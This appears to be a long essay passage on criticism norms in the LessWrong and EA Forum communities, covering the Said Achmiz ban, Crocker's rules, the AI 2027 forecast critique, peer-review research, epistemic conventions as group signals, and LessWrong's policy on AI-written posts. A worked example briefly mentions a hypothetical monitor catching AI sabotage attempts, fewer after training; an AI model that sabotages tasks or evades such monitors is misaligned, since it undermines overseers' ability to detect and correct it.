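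Arnold credited Achmiz with resisting fashionable ideas and maintaining websites that the community relied on, including GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. He wrote that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and good, but that the harm came from long exchanges in which no single comment was bad enough to punish. In the end, Achmiz was limited to three comments per post per week for three months.

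Arnold also criticized Sabien. He found it "a little sketchy" for Sabien to call a list "the basics" while blocking one of its critics. He thought it worse that Sabien had written *Killing Socrates*, a thinly veiled attack on Achmiz, in a place where Achmiz couldn't reply. Arnold leaned towards requiring that posts proposing site-wide norms be open to everyone's comments.

### The case for the ban

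In the summer of 2025 an author blocked Achmiz, who protested on his own page, and another long argument began. In August Habryka banned Achmiz for three years and explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025). In almost every one of the previous seven years, Habryka had spent around a hundred hours trying to get him to comment differently. Habryka feared that LessWrong could drift towards sneering, where people tear ideas down without saying what is wrong with them. He also feared the opposite, which he named after LinkedIn, where nobody criticises anybody. He granted that Achmiz protected the site from becoming like LinkedIn but thought he pushed it towards sneering.

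His argument has five main premises.

| Premise | Habryka's basis | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it | His "best guess" | Timing critics and authors |
| Achmiz's questions imply a judgement that he then denies making | His own reading, and what other users told him | Showing the comments to readers without the names |
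| Very few people vote deep in these threads, so the scores mislead authors | An impression, since he doesn't look at vote data | Publishing the number of voters at each depth |
| Authors can't safely ignore the questions | A comment by Achmiz, and assumptions about what readers infer | Asking readers what they conclude from silence |
| Milder measures failed | A record of warnings, author blocks and a rate limit | Checking the record |

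Only the last of these rests mainly on documents. The four longest threads Habryka lists total about 192,000 words, so the dispute certainly took a lot of time, but we can't tell from the word count whose fault that was. In a reply under the announcement, Achmiz said that mostly the moderators had started these threads and kept them going, and invited readers to check.

### The cost of answering

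If each hour a critic spends writing makes five hours of work for authors, a critic who writes for two hours a day makes ten. The critic can also stop replying at any point, while an author who does so looks evasive. Habryka compares this to an attack that brings down a website by flooding it with requests.

Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (May 2026), an 18,000-word reply, accepts that asking is usually easier than answering but calls the ratio of effort irrelevant. It argues that an honest author gains from a question that exposes a mistake, and that readers can downvote a stupid one. Other people can answer too, and everyone who reads the answer benefits. This is a good defence of any single question but a weaker one of a long series, because an author can run out of time even if every question is worth asking.

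Achmiz disputed Habryka's comparison to a mathematics seminar, where people soon lose patience with someone who keeps asking easily answered questions. He suggested finding all his comments that amounted to "Examples?" and counting how many had quickly received a list of examples. If few had, he reasoned, his questions were not easily answered and the comparison fails. Nobody seems to have done this count. A low share would support Achmiz less than he implies, since some authors will have had examples but decided not to reply.

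The kind of mistake a critic finds also matters. A commenter under Davis's post gave two examples. In one, a reader points out that a sum in a proof should start from one instead of zero, which is a real error even though the proof survives. In the other, someone says they need to fill the car with petrol and is told that they mean the tank. The commenter suggested that people who complained about Achmiz had the second kind of correction in mind, while his defenders were thinking of the first. Davis replied that authors who dislike criticism have a strong incentive to describe the first kind as the second.

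Vaniver, a board member of the organisation that runs LessWrong, replied to Davis that the two sides disagree about prices, with Davis and Achmiz setting the cost of an unpleasant exchange at zero and the moderators setting it higher. Davis answered that the cost isn't zero, but that a community should still urge its members to welcome correction. Davis argued that talk of prices gives them an excuse not to try.

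### Questions that carry a judgement

Habryka's main example is from 2018, when Achmiz commented on *Zetetic Explanation*, Benjamin Hoffman's post about teaching. Achmiz quoted two passages, one about skills for ordinary life and one about the skills of characters in time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories, and added only "Hm." He meant that fiction is a poor guide to ordinary life. Habryka reads the comment as implying that Hoffman had broken a norm and deserved punishment.

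Davis reads it as a relevant objection, and mentions once getting an email from Hoffman himself that consisted of two quotations and a row of question marks. Davis also corrects Habryka's claim that Achmiz made little intellectual effort in the rest of the thread, pointing out that Achmiz wrote almost 6,000 words there and that Habryka had at the time called one of Achmiz's comments "great".

The user jimmy, replying to Davis, thought the "Hm" did convey contempt, because it treated the mistake as too obvious to need explaining. He suggested another wording: doesn't this fall apart once we notice that you're talking about fiction, and what am I missing? That version would have taken Achmiz one more sentence, and it makes the same objection while leaving open that the critic has misread.

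Habryka uses an argument from economics to justify a heavy penalty. If someone gains *g* from an offence and gets caught with probability *p*, only a penalty larger than *g*/*p* will deter them. An insult that moderators can prove one time in ten therefore needs ten times the penalty of one they can always prove. But hidden insults are hard to prove because the same words might be innocent, so the rule sets the heaviest penalties where moderators are most likely to punish someone who meant no insult.

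Davis thinks the complaint about hidden judgement is a pretext. Habryka had said that LessWrong allows negative judgements and that he would handle open disdain better. Yet when Davis openly mocked the moderators for "pandering" to "cry-bullying" in July 2025, Habryka warned that such remarks could lead to a ban. Davis concludes that the real offence is to think badly of the wrong people. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a site can consistently forbid both insults and hints while allowing plain criticism, including Jimmy's wording.

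Anna Salamon, who used to run CFAR, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on bad motives. In her account, nobody can define many useful concepts from the ground up. Achmiz would ask about such a concept as if he were a beginner, the author would offer a rough description, and Achmiz would then test it as a strict definition. If he had challenged the concept openly from the start, the author could have admitted they had no definition and kept using it.

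### Votes, silence and blocking

According to Habryka, many people vote on the first comment in a thread, but about three replies down the voters are mostly moderators and a few very active users who follow Achmiz. He says authors then mistake the scores for the opinion of the site's users in general. He isn't confident of this and wouldn't have banned anyone over it. Davis argues that votes generally deal well enough with bad questions, but doesn't address the claim about deep threads. That claim is the easiest premise to settle, because LessWrong has the data and could publish totals without revealing how anyone voted.

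Habryka quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that an author who doesn't answer a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". Davis points out that Achmiz qualified this the same day, saying that someone else could answer, or the author could do so in later work. In 2023 Achmiz also told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought unproductive, including his. Davis still insists that silence is some evidence that an author has no answer.

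How strongly an author's silence suggests that they have no examples depends on how often other authors stay silent. Suppose 20% of authors asked for examples have none, and 80% of those stay silent. If half of the authors who do have examples also stay silent, silence raises the chance that an author has none only from 20% to 29%. If just a tenth of them stay silent, the chance rises to 67%. Silence is therefore more damaging in a community that expects authors to reply, which partly supports Habryka. But that expectation is a norm, and the moderators say that most of the site doesn't share it.

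Authors who found Achmiz tiresome could block him, and eight had done so. Davis considers that enough, since most people could have kept reading him and the moderators could have done more to publicise the feature, which at least one commenter under Davis's post had never heard of. Another commenter called this disingenuous because Achmiz had publicly called people cowards for blocking him. Davis replied that blocking someone on Twitter doesn't stop them from complaining about it either. Achmiz denied calling for anyone to be punished and proposed other remedies, such as a button to hide a user's comments or separate areas for rough and finished ideas.

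### The authors who complained

Habryka also wrote that many top authors named Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. When Davis checked, Scott Alexander, whom Habryka had listed, said he had no direct opinion and couldn't remember any personal experience of Achmiz. Alexander later said he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation from around 2019. Jacob Falkovich, also on the list, had written in 2018 that his view of Achmiz turned from negative to positive once he learned the disagreeableness was deliberate.

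Achmiz overstated the opposite case, saying that no such claim had ever proved true. Habryka then found a comment in which Sabien told Achmiz that an essay was "not on LessWrong because of you, specifically". In 2023, Arnold had recalled complaints from seven users with at least 2,000 karma, one of whom said they had left because of Achmiz.

Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even without any complaints, because he had seen enough for himself. Davis replies that if Achmiz was driving authors away, authors should have complained, so the complaints are evidence about whether he was, even if Habryka didn't rely on them. The complaints clearly show that Achmiz put some people off, but they don't prove the claim about "many top authors".

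### Agreeing on rigour without agreeing on enforcement

The dispute was over how often one person may ask an author for examples, in what tone, and who decides when the author has done enough. A written norm that authors should give examples doesn't settle these questions. Nobody in the dispute argued against rigour. Habryka endorsed the principle that people who feel hurt by criticism can't expect the site to protect them from it. Sabien wanted writers to welcome requests for clearer claims, and Achmiz made such a request when he asked an author, "Could you cite some such cases?" Yet Sabien kept an essay off the site because of Achmiz.

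Habryka ultimately decided the moderation disputes himself. He considered a panel of judges but rejected it because he thought its members would have too little at stake to do the job well. He promised that users who disagreed with a decision could write posts saying so. But when a user named Sting posted to ask which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka removed the post from the site's listings and made it a comment under his own announcement, to avoid arguing the case again. Davis went through 80 unlisted posts and found no similar case. Davis's own, much longer critique did appear on LessWrong.

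Salamon accepted Habryka's authority but disagreed with his diagnosis. She argued that a site whose moderators have limited energy may have to remove someone who keeps exhausting them, even if he has broken no explicit rule. Her own experience with Achmiz had been good, and she would have tried letting individual authors block him first.

The ban also allows a rough test of both views. If Habryka is right, authors who had stayed away should have posted more since August 2025, and newcomers should be more likely to write a second post. If Davis is right, more claims should now appear without examples, and fewer readers should ask for examples. Anyone could count these from public posts and comments, though other changes to the site since then could also have affected the counts.

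## Crocker's rules, bluntness and politeness in criticism

Some people declare Crocker's rules, inviting others to be as blunt with them as they like and agreeing in advance to put up with contempt. The authors who found Achmiz's comments contemptuous had never agreed to this.

### What the declaration permits

The rules take their name from Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer and early contributor to Wikipedia. The Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, were already using the name on their mailing list in September 1999. Yudkowsky (1999) explained there, in *Crocker's Rules*, that he understood the rules to mean anyone could say anything to him, and any offence he took was his own fault. He was not claiming the right to say anything to other people and blame them for taking offence.

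Some list members misunderstood the rules. Within an hour, one called k_aegis had concluded that they work only when both parties agree to them. Another, Hal Finney, objected that people who followed them would constantly offend everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the rules are about "what you read, not what you write". If Ann declares them and Ben doesn't, Ben may tell Ann that her proof is rubbish, but Ann still owes Ben ordinary courtesy. LessWrong's *Crocker's rules* page adds that nobody can impose the rules on a forum or use them to exclude anyone.

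By this standard, the last line of the invented post on monitors is badly worded. "Crocker's rules apply in the comments" sounds like permission for commenters to be rude to one another. The author can only speak for themselves, and should have written "You can be as blunt with me as you like."

Crocker himself tried not to give offence. He shared Finney's preference for a maxim from computer network design, to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. He complained about people so fragile that the honest content of a message offends them. He agreed that politeness had evolved for good reasons, but wrote that pain had too, and that people might transcend both.

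A declaration of Crocker's rules doesn't cover everyone who reads the criticism. In a 2018 discussion under LWN's *Too many lords, not enough stewards*, one reader suggested that Linux developers could publicly accept them while promising to be polite themselves. Another pointed out that hundreds of other people who haven't opted in may read a message on a mailing list. The same is true of a forum, where a newcomer who sees an author called an idiot may not know that the author invited it.

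The declaration is also a promise that some people will make but be unable to keep. Finney worried that they would hide their hurt and become resentful. Yudkowsky accepted the point and did not want anyone to adopt the rules under peer pressure. Such pressure is a risk on a forum where accepting harsh criticism earns respect.

### Saving time and losing it

Yudkowsky argued that bluntness lets people tell him unpleasant truths, and tell him quickly. One LessWrong user pointed out that a critic who adds reassurances has to work out which ones the community expects, and then everyone has to read them. The user added that reassurances stop meaning anything if they are compulsory. Someone replied that "please" takes almost no effort to say and still hasn't become meaningless, though most reassurances are much longer.

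Finney's case for politeness was also about saving time, because people who give offence have to spend time repairing the damage. Whether politeness saves time overall depends on how many people read the comment, how long a quarrel would last and how much less likely politeness makes one. Suppose a critic adds 50 words of reassurance to a comment that 600 people read at 240 words a minute. Those readers spend about two hours in total on the extra words. If a quarrel would take up ten hours, the reassurance saves time only if it makes a quarrel at least 21 percentage points less likely. With 60 readers, a reduction of about two points would be enough.

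This calculation leaves out people who stop writing. One newcomer to the EA Forum said that the way people argued there had made them terrified to post anything, including that comment. But politeness can also distort a discussion. Another user argued that many people already prefer to avoid conflict, so a norm that makes criticism harder to express than praise will leave readers with too high an opinion of the work under discussion.

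### Combat and nurture cultures

In *Conversational Cultures* (2018), the LessWrong user Ruby distinguishes two ways of arguing. In a combat culture, people attack each other's views as hard as they can and nobody takes it as hostility. In a nurture culture, people put each other's comfort and their relationships first, so they show goodwill when they disagree.

The two differ in what a blunt remark means. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described a meeting in his first days at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He was the youngest person there, and when he ventured an opinion, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg felt a warm glow and thought he had found a home, because Kahn had taken him seriously enough to disagree. Ruby contrasts him with an invented analyst who hears a similarly flat dismissal after her first big presentation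 and concludes that she has failed.

Combat culture depends on trust built up beforehand. Old friends have this trust, and so do mathematicians, who see everyone make mistakes and get used to pointing them out. Ruby regretted that some readers had used "combat culture" for any aggressive discussion. A discussion in which people feel attacked isn't combat culture in this sense, and politeness that hides hostility isn't nurture culture either.

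By declaring Crocker's rules, an author tells strangers who lack this trust how a blunt remark will be received. Kahn and Ellsberg already knew this from knowing the people around them. Alignment researchers who have worked together for years may not need the declaration either. On the Alignment Forum, a commenter mocked outside researchers who had neither the trust nor the declaration, and a moderator moved the comment.

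### Offence and status

Wei Dai doubts that careful wording can stop criticism from giving offence. In *The Nature of Offense*, he proposes that to give offence is to imply that a person or group has, or should have, low status. He applied this to the dispute over Achmiz in 2025, arguing that strong criticism is essentially impossible to deliver without offence because it almost always implies that its target deserves less respect for having written something seriously flawed. He asked whether anyone had managed to rewrite Achmiz's comment to be just as critical without offending anybody. A moderator agreed that many good comments on LessWrong lower somebody's status, and said that an author who tried to ban all such comments would have to block more than 30 users.

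Dai is right that some loss of respect is unavoidable, because a mistake is evidence about the person who made it. But the size of the loss depends on how strongly the mistake suggests carelessness, and a critic can address that. Suppose readers think an author is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful authors make a certain mistake in 10% of their posts and careless ones in 20%. Pointing out the mistake lowers the chance that the author is careful from 50% to 33%. If the critic can truthfully add that careful authors make it almost as often as careless ones, say in 18% of their posts, the chance falls only to 47%, and the criticism of the post is just as strong.

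Insults do the reverse. "Only an idiot would make this mistake" implies that careful people never do, which is usually false.

### One criticism in three versions

The invented post on monitors reported that a monitor caught 80 of 100 sabotage attempts before training and 62 of 100 afterwards. Suppose a reader notices that the author used different tasks in the two halves of the test. A blunt critic might write:

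> Your comparison doesn't work. You used different tasks before and after training, so the change of tasks could explain the entire fall from 80 to 62. Rerun both tests on the same tasks.

A polite critic might write:

> Thanks for giving the counts. You used different tasks before and after training, so the fall from 80 to 62 could be entirely due to the change in tasks. Could you rerun both tests on the same tasks?

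And a very anxious one:

> I really enjoyed this, and I'm no expert on monitors, so I'm probably missing something. Please don't take this as a criticism of you or of all the work you clearly put in. I just wondered whether using different tasks before and after training might have affected the results a little? Feel free to ignore this if you've already thought about it!

| Version | Words | What the author learns | Implied judgement of the author |
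|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 32 | The flaw, how much it could explain, and how to fix it | Made a serious mistake |
| Polite | 35 | The same | Made a serious mistake, but reported the results openly |
| Heavily disclaimed | 62 | That there may be a small flaw | May be too fragile for plain criticism |

Politeness adds three words here and removes nothing the author needs. The disclaimers nearly double the length and make the comment misleading. "A little" is wrong if the tasks could explain the whole result, and a critic who is 90% sure of the flaw shouldn't write "I'm probably missing something". An author who takes the comment at face value could reasonably ignore it.

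Some disclaimers, such as "I have never run a test like this", help the author decide how much weight to give an objection. A LessWrong user has also suggested that people who post a rant or speculate about someone's motives should say so at the top, mainly so that they notice what they are doing and perhaps reconsider. The user's evidence was mostly personal experience, and a sceptic replied that such a label could make rants more common by giving writers an excuse.

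### Calling the AI 2027 models "bad"

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks of its release in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, also published models of when AI would match the best human programmers while working much faster and more cheaply. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) posted *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

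One of his main targets was a curve for the length of task that AI can complete. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years from any starting point, even if today's AI could only manage tasks that last a nanosecond. The forecasters had given this curve about a 40% weight and had not allowed for any uncertainty about the 10%.

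Much of the response was about the word "bad" in the critique's title. An EA Forum user who admired the critique asked people to avoid negative adjectives, and admitted that part of them no longer wanted to engage with titotal. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the word was justified because many people read only the title, and titotal wanted to tell them that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, called the substance excellent but objected to using a title to lower the status of someone's work. A commenter called this objection an isolated demand for rigour, since *AI 2027* had also used gripping storytelling and a media campaign to gain prestige.

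"Bad" doesn't tell readers what is wrong with the models. A title such as "An AI 2027 curve hits infinity within four years from any starting point" would have been harsher and more useful. "A deep critique of AI 2027's timeline models" would have been enough even if, as someone argued in defense of the word, the post listed too many faults for a specific title.

Whether titotal's critique was accurate depends on the standard. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters acknowledged outright errors and said they had paid titotal $500 for finding some of them. Addressing one of his points directly made the median date nine months later. Addressing all of his and another critic's points, along with a few smaller fixes, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55%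 to 30%. These large changes show that the model had faults, but not that AI will be slow to arrive.

The forecasters still denied that the model was bad, because they compared it with relying on intuition alone. Titotal, who described himself as "a physicist, not a Rationalist", wanted a model to have strong theoretical or empirical support before anyone based life decisions on it. Using the word "bad" obscured the fact that a model could meet their standard but not his, and this disagreement matters more than whether the title was rude.

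The criticism was rude by Dai's definition because it lowered the status of the forecasters' work. They had invited criticism by offering to pay for corrections, but that is not the same as declaring Crocker's rules.

The quarrel took up a lot of attention, but the technical work continued. Other users analysed the curve, and the forecasters built a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. The argument over fairness also produced useful facts. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, one of the forecasters said that the timeline model had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the timeline model.

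### Research on harsh feedback

Studies of peer review show that harsh reviews are common and harmful. *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM* (Silbiger and Stubler, 2019) surveyed 1,106 scientists, and more than half said they had received an unprofessional review. Women and people of colour were more likely than white men to report that such reviews had damaged their confidence or productivity. People who had received an unprofessional review may have been more likely to respond, and the survey couldn't show whether the reviews' scientific criticisms were correct.

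Gerwing and colleagues (2020) examined 1,491 sets of reviewer comments for *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*. They found that 12% contained something unprofessional about the authors or their work, while 41% contained incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported criticism. Civility rules would do little about the second problem, which was more common.

Rudeness can distract readers from the subject. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues showed 1,183 Americans a balanced blog post about a new technology with either civil or uncivil comments beneath it. The uncivil comments pushed supporters and opponents of the technology further apart in how risky they thought it was. The study measured opinions and did not test whether readers understood the post.

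The best evidence that rudeness makes people worse at their work comes from medicine. In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, Riskin and colleagues (2015) had 24 hospital teams treat a simulated sick baby while a visiting expert observed. Teams that heard mildly rude remarks from the expert scored 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for procedures, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the other teams. But the remarks were unrelated to the teams' performance, whereas blunt criticism such as "Your comparison doesn't work" at least directs the author's attention to the mistake.

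Only one of the five studies, on Wikipedia, compares corrected errors with lost contributors. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker et al., 2011) analysed 400,000 revisions to see what happened to editors after someone undid their work. Many of them contributed less, but the encyclopedia gained more good work than it lost. The damage was greatest when a very experienced editor undid a newcomer's edit. Undoing an edit is blunt, but the explanation can be kind or nasty, so even this study doesn't isolate tone. None of the five tested whether more authors fix a mistake after a blunt correction or after a polite version of the same correction.

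### The two forums' written norms

The EA Forum's guide to norms puts kindness first. It asks users to be at least civil, to assume good faith and not to sneer, and warns that moderators may delete needlessly rude comments or ban the people who write them. It also welcomes disagreement. LessWrong's standard advice to commenters is about reasoning. It asks them to explain instead of persuading, offer concrete predictions, be curious about what the other person thinks, and be ready to admit a mistake. LessWrong's moderators don't require every discussion to be gentle, but they let authors set stricter norms under their own posts.

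One EA Forum user attributed the difference in norms to the forums' purposes, saying that LessWrong users treat bluntness as a quick way to discard bad ideas, while the EA Forum belongs to a movement that needs newcomers to feel welcome. Many posts about AI, including titotal's critique, appear on both forums. A critic posting the same comment on both could use the polite version about the monitor tests, which would satisfy either set of norms.

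## Do the conventions mainly signal group membership?

A critic who rewords a comment to suit each forum wants it to be useful, but may also want to fit in. Some people suspect that authors who write "epistemic status" or "crux" mostly want to fit in. Put as an argument, the suspicion goes like this:

1. Members of the LessWrong community use the conventions more than outsiders do.
2. Readers there reward authors for using them.
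3. Authors who use them are hardly more reliable than authors who don't.
4. So authors use them mainly to show that they belong.

The conclusion could be false even if the three premises are true. The statement "I ran nothing myself" helps readers weigh a post as long as it is true, even if the author is generally careless. But if the premises hold, readers should stop treating the conventions as a sign that the author thinks carefully.

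### Who uses them, and what readers reward

Nobody seems to have compared how often insiders and outsiders use the conventions. The names are local to the community, since few people say "double crux" without having learned it from LessWrong or one of its readers. The habits behind the names are less local. Climate scientists have their own probability scale, and nine of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations. In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie found almost no structured lists of uncertainties or numerical estimates of the remaining risk. Putting numbers on doubts may therefore distinguish forum authors more than admitting doubts does, although the audit covered only papers, not forum posts.

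The evidence that readers reward the conventions comes mostly from authors' impressions. One EA Forum user was "pretty sure" of getting downvoted for not making modesty obvious, and Zuegel's readers praised her headers. Members of the public in the experiments on sports forecasts also preferred advisers who gave percentages, so a LessWrong user who upvotes a stated probability isn't necessarily rewarding group membership. LessWrong could test whether readers reward the header by hiding it from a random half of a post's readers and comparing the two groups' votes.

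As for reliability, involvement in the community explained less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence on LessWrong's quiz. But the survey didn't ask whether people used the conventions when they wrote. The closest thing to evidence about posts is a small check on the EA Forum.

### A check of 20 popular posts

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that if all he knew about a post was that it had high karma, there was still a "non-trivial" probability that he would find significant problems in its reasoning. An EA Forum user later randomly sampled 20 high-karma posts and guessed that this probability was about 30%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%.

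If 30% means that six of the 20 posts had problems, the small sample alone would give an interval of about 16% to 48%. The user's interval is only slightly wider, so it barely allows for mistakes in the user's own judgement. No second reader rated the posts, and the user admitted to being very opinionated. The check was also done before the EA Forum separated agreement from karma, and it covered posts on that forum, which discusses many subjects besides alignment.

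The result is a reason not to treat karma as a measure of rigour. It provides almost no evidence about the conventions, because the user didn't compare posts with and without headers or credences. To make that comparison, reviewers would have to judge posts with the headers removed. They would need about 290 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20% rates of serious problems.

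### When a signal is informative

Suppose that 60% of careful authors and 50% of careless ones add a header, and that a reader thinks an author is equally likely to be either. If the reader then sees a header,

P(careful | header) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

A missing header would lower the probability that the author is careful to 44%. Neither result is far from 50%. By contrast, if 30% of careful authors and 3% of careless ones had a good public forecasting record, seeing such a record would raise the probability to 91%.

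A signal stays informative only if careless authors have a reason not to copy it. If readers' approval is worth *B* to an author, the signal separates the two groups when

cost to a careful author < *B* < cost to a careless author

Effort alone doesn't distinguish careful authors from careless ones. The user who checked the 20 posts also suggested adding fields to the EA Forum's editor, and estimated that authors would need two minutes to fill in an epistemic status and 30 minutes to describe a post's limitations. A careless author could fill in both at least as quickly as a careful one.

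Offering to bet is some evidence that an author's stated confidence is reliable, because overconfident authors lose money on average. An author who is 70% sure of each of many claims can offer to risk $70 to win $30 on each. If 70% of the claims come true, the author breaks even. If only half do, the author loses an average of $20 per bet. Authors who don't know they are overconfident will still offer the bets, so settled bets are better evidence than offers.

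The conventions can be ranked roughly by how hard they are to fake, starting with the easiest.

| Convention | What a careless author needs to imitate it | What could expose the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge or vague header | A few words | Almost nothing |
| Crocker's rules | One sentence | An angry reply to a blunt comment |
| Steelman or list of cruxes | Some knowledge of the debate | A question about what would follow if a crux were false |
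| Header that reports work done | A lie | A request for the data |
| Credence in a checkable claim | A number | The outcomes of many such claims |
| Saying what would change one's mind | A threshold and a date | No change of mind when the condition is met |
| Passing an Ideological Turing Test | A good grasp of the other side's reasons | Judges from the other side |
| Bet | Money | Losing it |
| Scored prediction record | Years of good forecasts, or easy questions | Other people's scores on the same questions |

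The signalling argument is strongest for the conventions in the top rows, which are very easy to imitate. It is weak for those in the bottom rows, which people outside the culture also use. One EA Forum user complained that nobody in the community "talks normal" and that its jargon is great for looking smart but not for being understood. In *Invitation for bets*, the same critic offered to bet $20, payable to the winner's chosen charity, that Anthropic's revenue in 2027 would be under $257 billion, half of what its growth from 2023 to 2025 would imply. A $20 stake is little evidence of how sure the critic is, but the terms are clear enough for anyone to check who won.

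### Self-protection and shorthand

Authors may also use the conventions to avoid looking bad. An EA Forum essay calls this "defensive writing", which means choosing words to protect the author's image rather than to help the reader. For example, "I claim this is" adds only a show of humility to "this is". Similarly, an author who describes 50 books when only one mattered shows diligence but wastes the reader's time. But the essay defends "in my opinion" where it helps readers decide how much to defer to the author.

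Defensive writing can be hard to stop because once most writers disclaim a disreputable view, the first to leave out the disclaimer looks suspicious. A commenter described an "arms race of humble writing" on the EA Forum, in which plainly worded ideas look worse by comparison. The commenter wanted to write more plainly but cared too much about the arguments to risk making them look worse.

Self-protection can explain a lot of the caution, since scientists outside LessWrong also hedge to protect themselves. Throwaway accounts would help separate self-protection and group signaling from other motives, because an author who uses one has no reputation to protect and no standing in the group to gain. If headers and credences are as common in posts from those accounts as in others, authors are probably using them to inform readers, or out of habit.

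Names such as "crux" also save time among people who know them. If the word saves each of those readers five seconds and takes everyone else two minutes to look up, it saves time overall only when more than 96% of readers know it. Most Alignment Forum readers probably do, but many machine learning researchers probably don't. Saving time also doesn't explain loose uses. "The main crux" is no quicker to read than "the main point", so an author who means only that has some other reason for choosing it, such as habit or a wish to sound like the rest of the group.

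### The defence of the shibboleth

A shibboleth is a word or custom by which members of a group recognise one another. In a LessWrong comment, Sabien defended one such custom, which is to say outright that you are describing your own subjective experience even when this is obvious. He argued that it reassures readers who want to separate opinion from fact. They can tell that the author won't take this as an attack, he wrote, "because I took a second to speak the shibboleth".

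If Sabien is right, a convention can both mark membership and inform readers. A reader who recognises the author as someone who expects to be scored on accuracy can take "70%" literally, whereas a politician's "70%" might only mean "probably". But this depends on members using the words in the same way, and they don't always do so. For example, "epistemic status" alone can introduce six kinds of information.

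Sabien also defended opening a harsh remark with "I know this is rude, but". He thought it let people share a useful thought when they lacked the time or skill to soften it, and made it easier for others to object. The person he was answering accepted this in principle but had the impression that, more than half the time, the phrase mainly shielded the writer from criticism. Another user found text with many disclaimers hard to follow and worried about missing the point. A shibboleth can at best show readers who recognise it how an author means a claim.

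### What outsiders say

Academics who study the AI safety community describe shared habits that go well beyond vocabulary. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that properly evaluating the community's claims requires understanding how it combines them with its moral convictions.

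The study supports the idea that insiders have a common culture, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities, so it can't show which habits are distinctive. Every academic discipline also has shared methods, which may be good or bad. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, none of the three comments discussed the paper's argument. Two were about making such texts easier to read, and the third explained that the poster hadn't written the paper.

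Other researchers have studied the gap between people who work on alignment and those who work on AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms such as biased algorithms. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes two communities with distinct norms that have often had little contact and can talk past each other. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), subfields often share terms, including "alignment", but differ in motivation and scope. A familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense may mislead outsiders more than "crux" does, because they won't think to look it up.

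Some outsiders compare the community to a religion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research on "implicitly religious" thought experiments discussed on LessWrong. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view alignment with the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger wrote on LessWrong that the site's unsupported claims lead some established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very sure of themselves. The conventions are supposed to prevent this kind of overconfidence, so either they haven't worked or these academics haven't noticed that they do.

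Insiders have practical reasons to look for signs of membership. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than checking a stranger from the internet. Familiar wording could serve as a rough substitute for knowing the person, but relying on it would favour applicants who have learned the style over equally good ones who haven't. *Against EA community received wisdom* recommends peer review for decision-makers who can't assess technical work themselves. Reviewers have biases too, but their job is to examine the work.

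### LessWrong's rules on AI-written posts

A language model can write an epistemic status header, a steelman and a list of cruxes in seconds, which undermines the claims that these conventions signal care or group membership. Suppose AI tools led 95% of careful authors and 95% of careless authors to add a header. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that an author was careful would still think so after seeing one. The conventions would also stop identifying insiders, because a stranger could ask a model to write like a LessWrong user.

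LessWrong's first rules on AI-assisted writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, relied on authors' effort and honesty. Established users who wrote with AI had to vouch for everything in the post, and the moderators suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words, but readers had no way to check either.

The current policy, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, was online by mid-March 2026. It asks authors to separate AI text from their own.

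| How the text came about | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it, and AI edited it lightly at most | The ordinary text of the post |
| A person wrote it with facts, arguments or examples found with AI's help | The ordinary text, unless the person borrowed the AI's wording |
| AI wrote it or substantially revised a person's draft | A labelled block that names the model |
| A person edited AI's draft | A labelled block that names the model |

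Authors can instead put AI text in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Software rejects any post whose text outside these sections scores above a threshold for AI writing, even if the post is by an established user. First-time users face "closer to a zero-LLM policy" and can expect rejection if their post consists mostly of AI sections.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. One moderator gave the example "Y felt off to me". If a model made up that experience, editing the sentence or labelling the post "50% AI written" doesn't make it true. The same applies to epistemic statuses and credences, which are reports of the author's state of mind.

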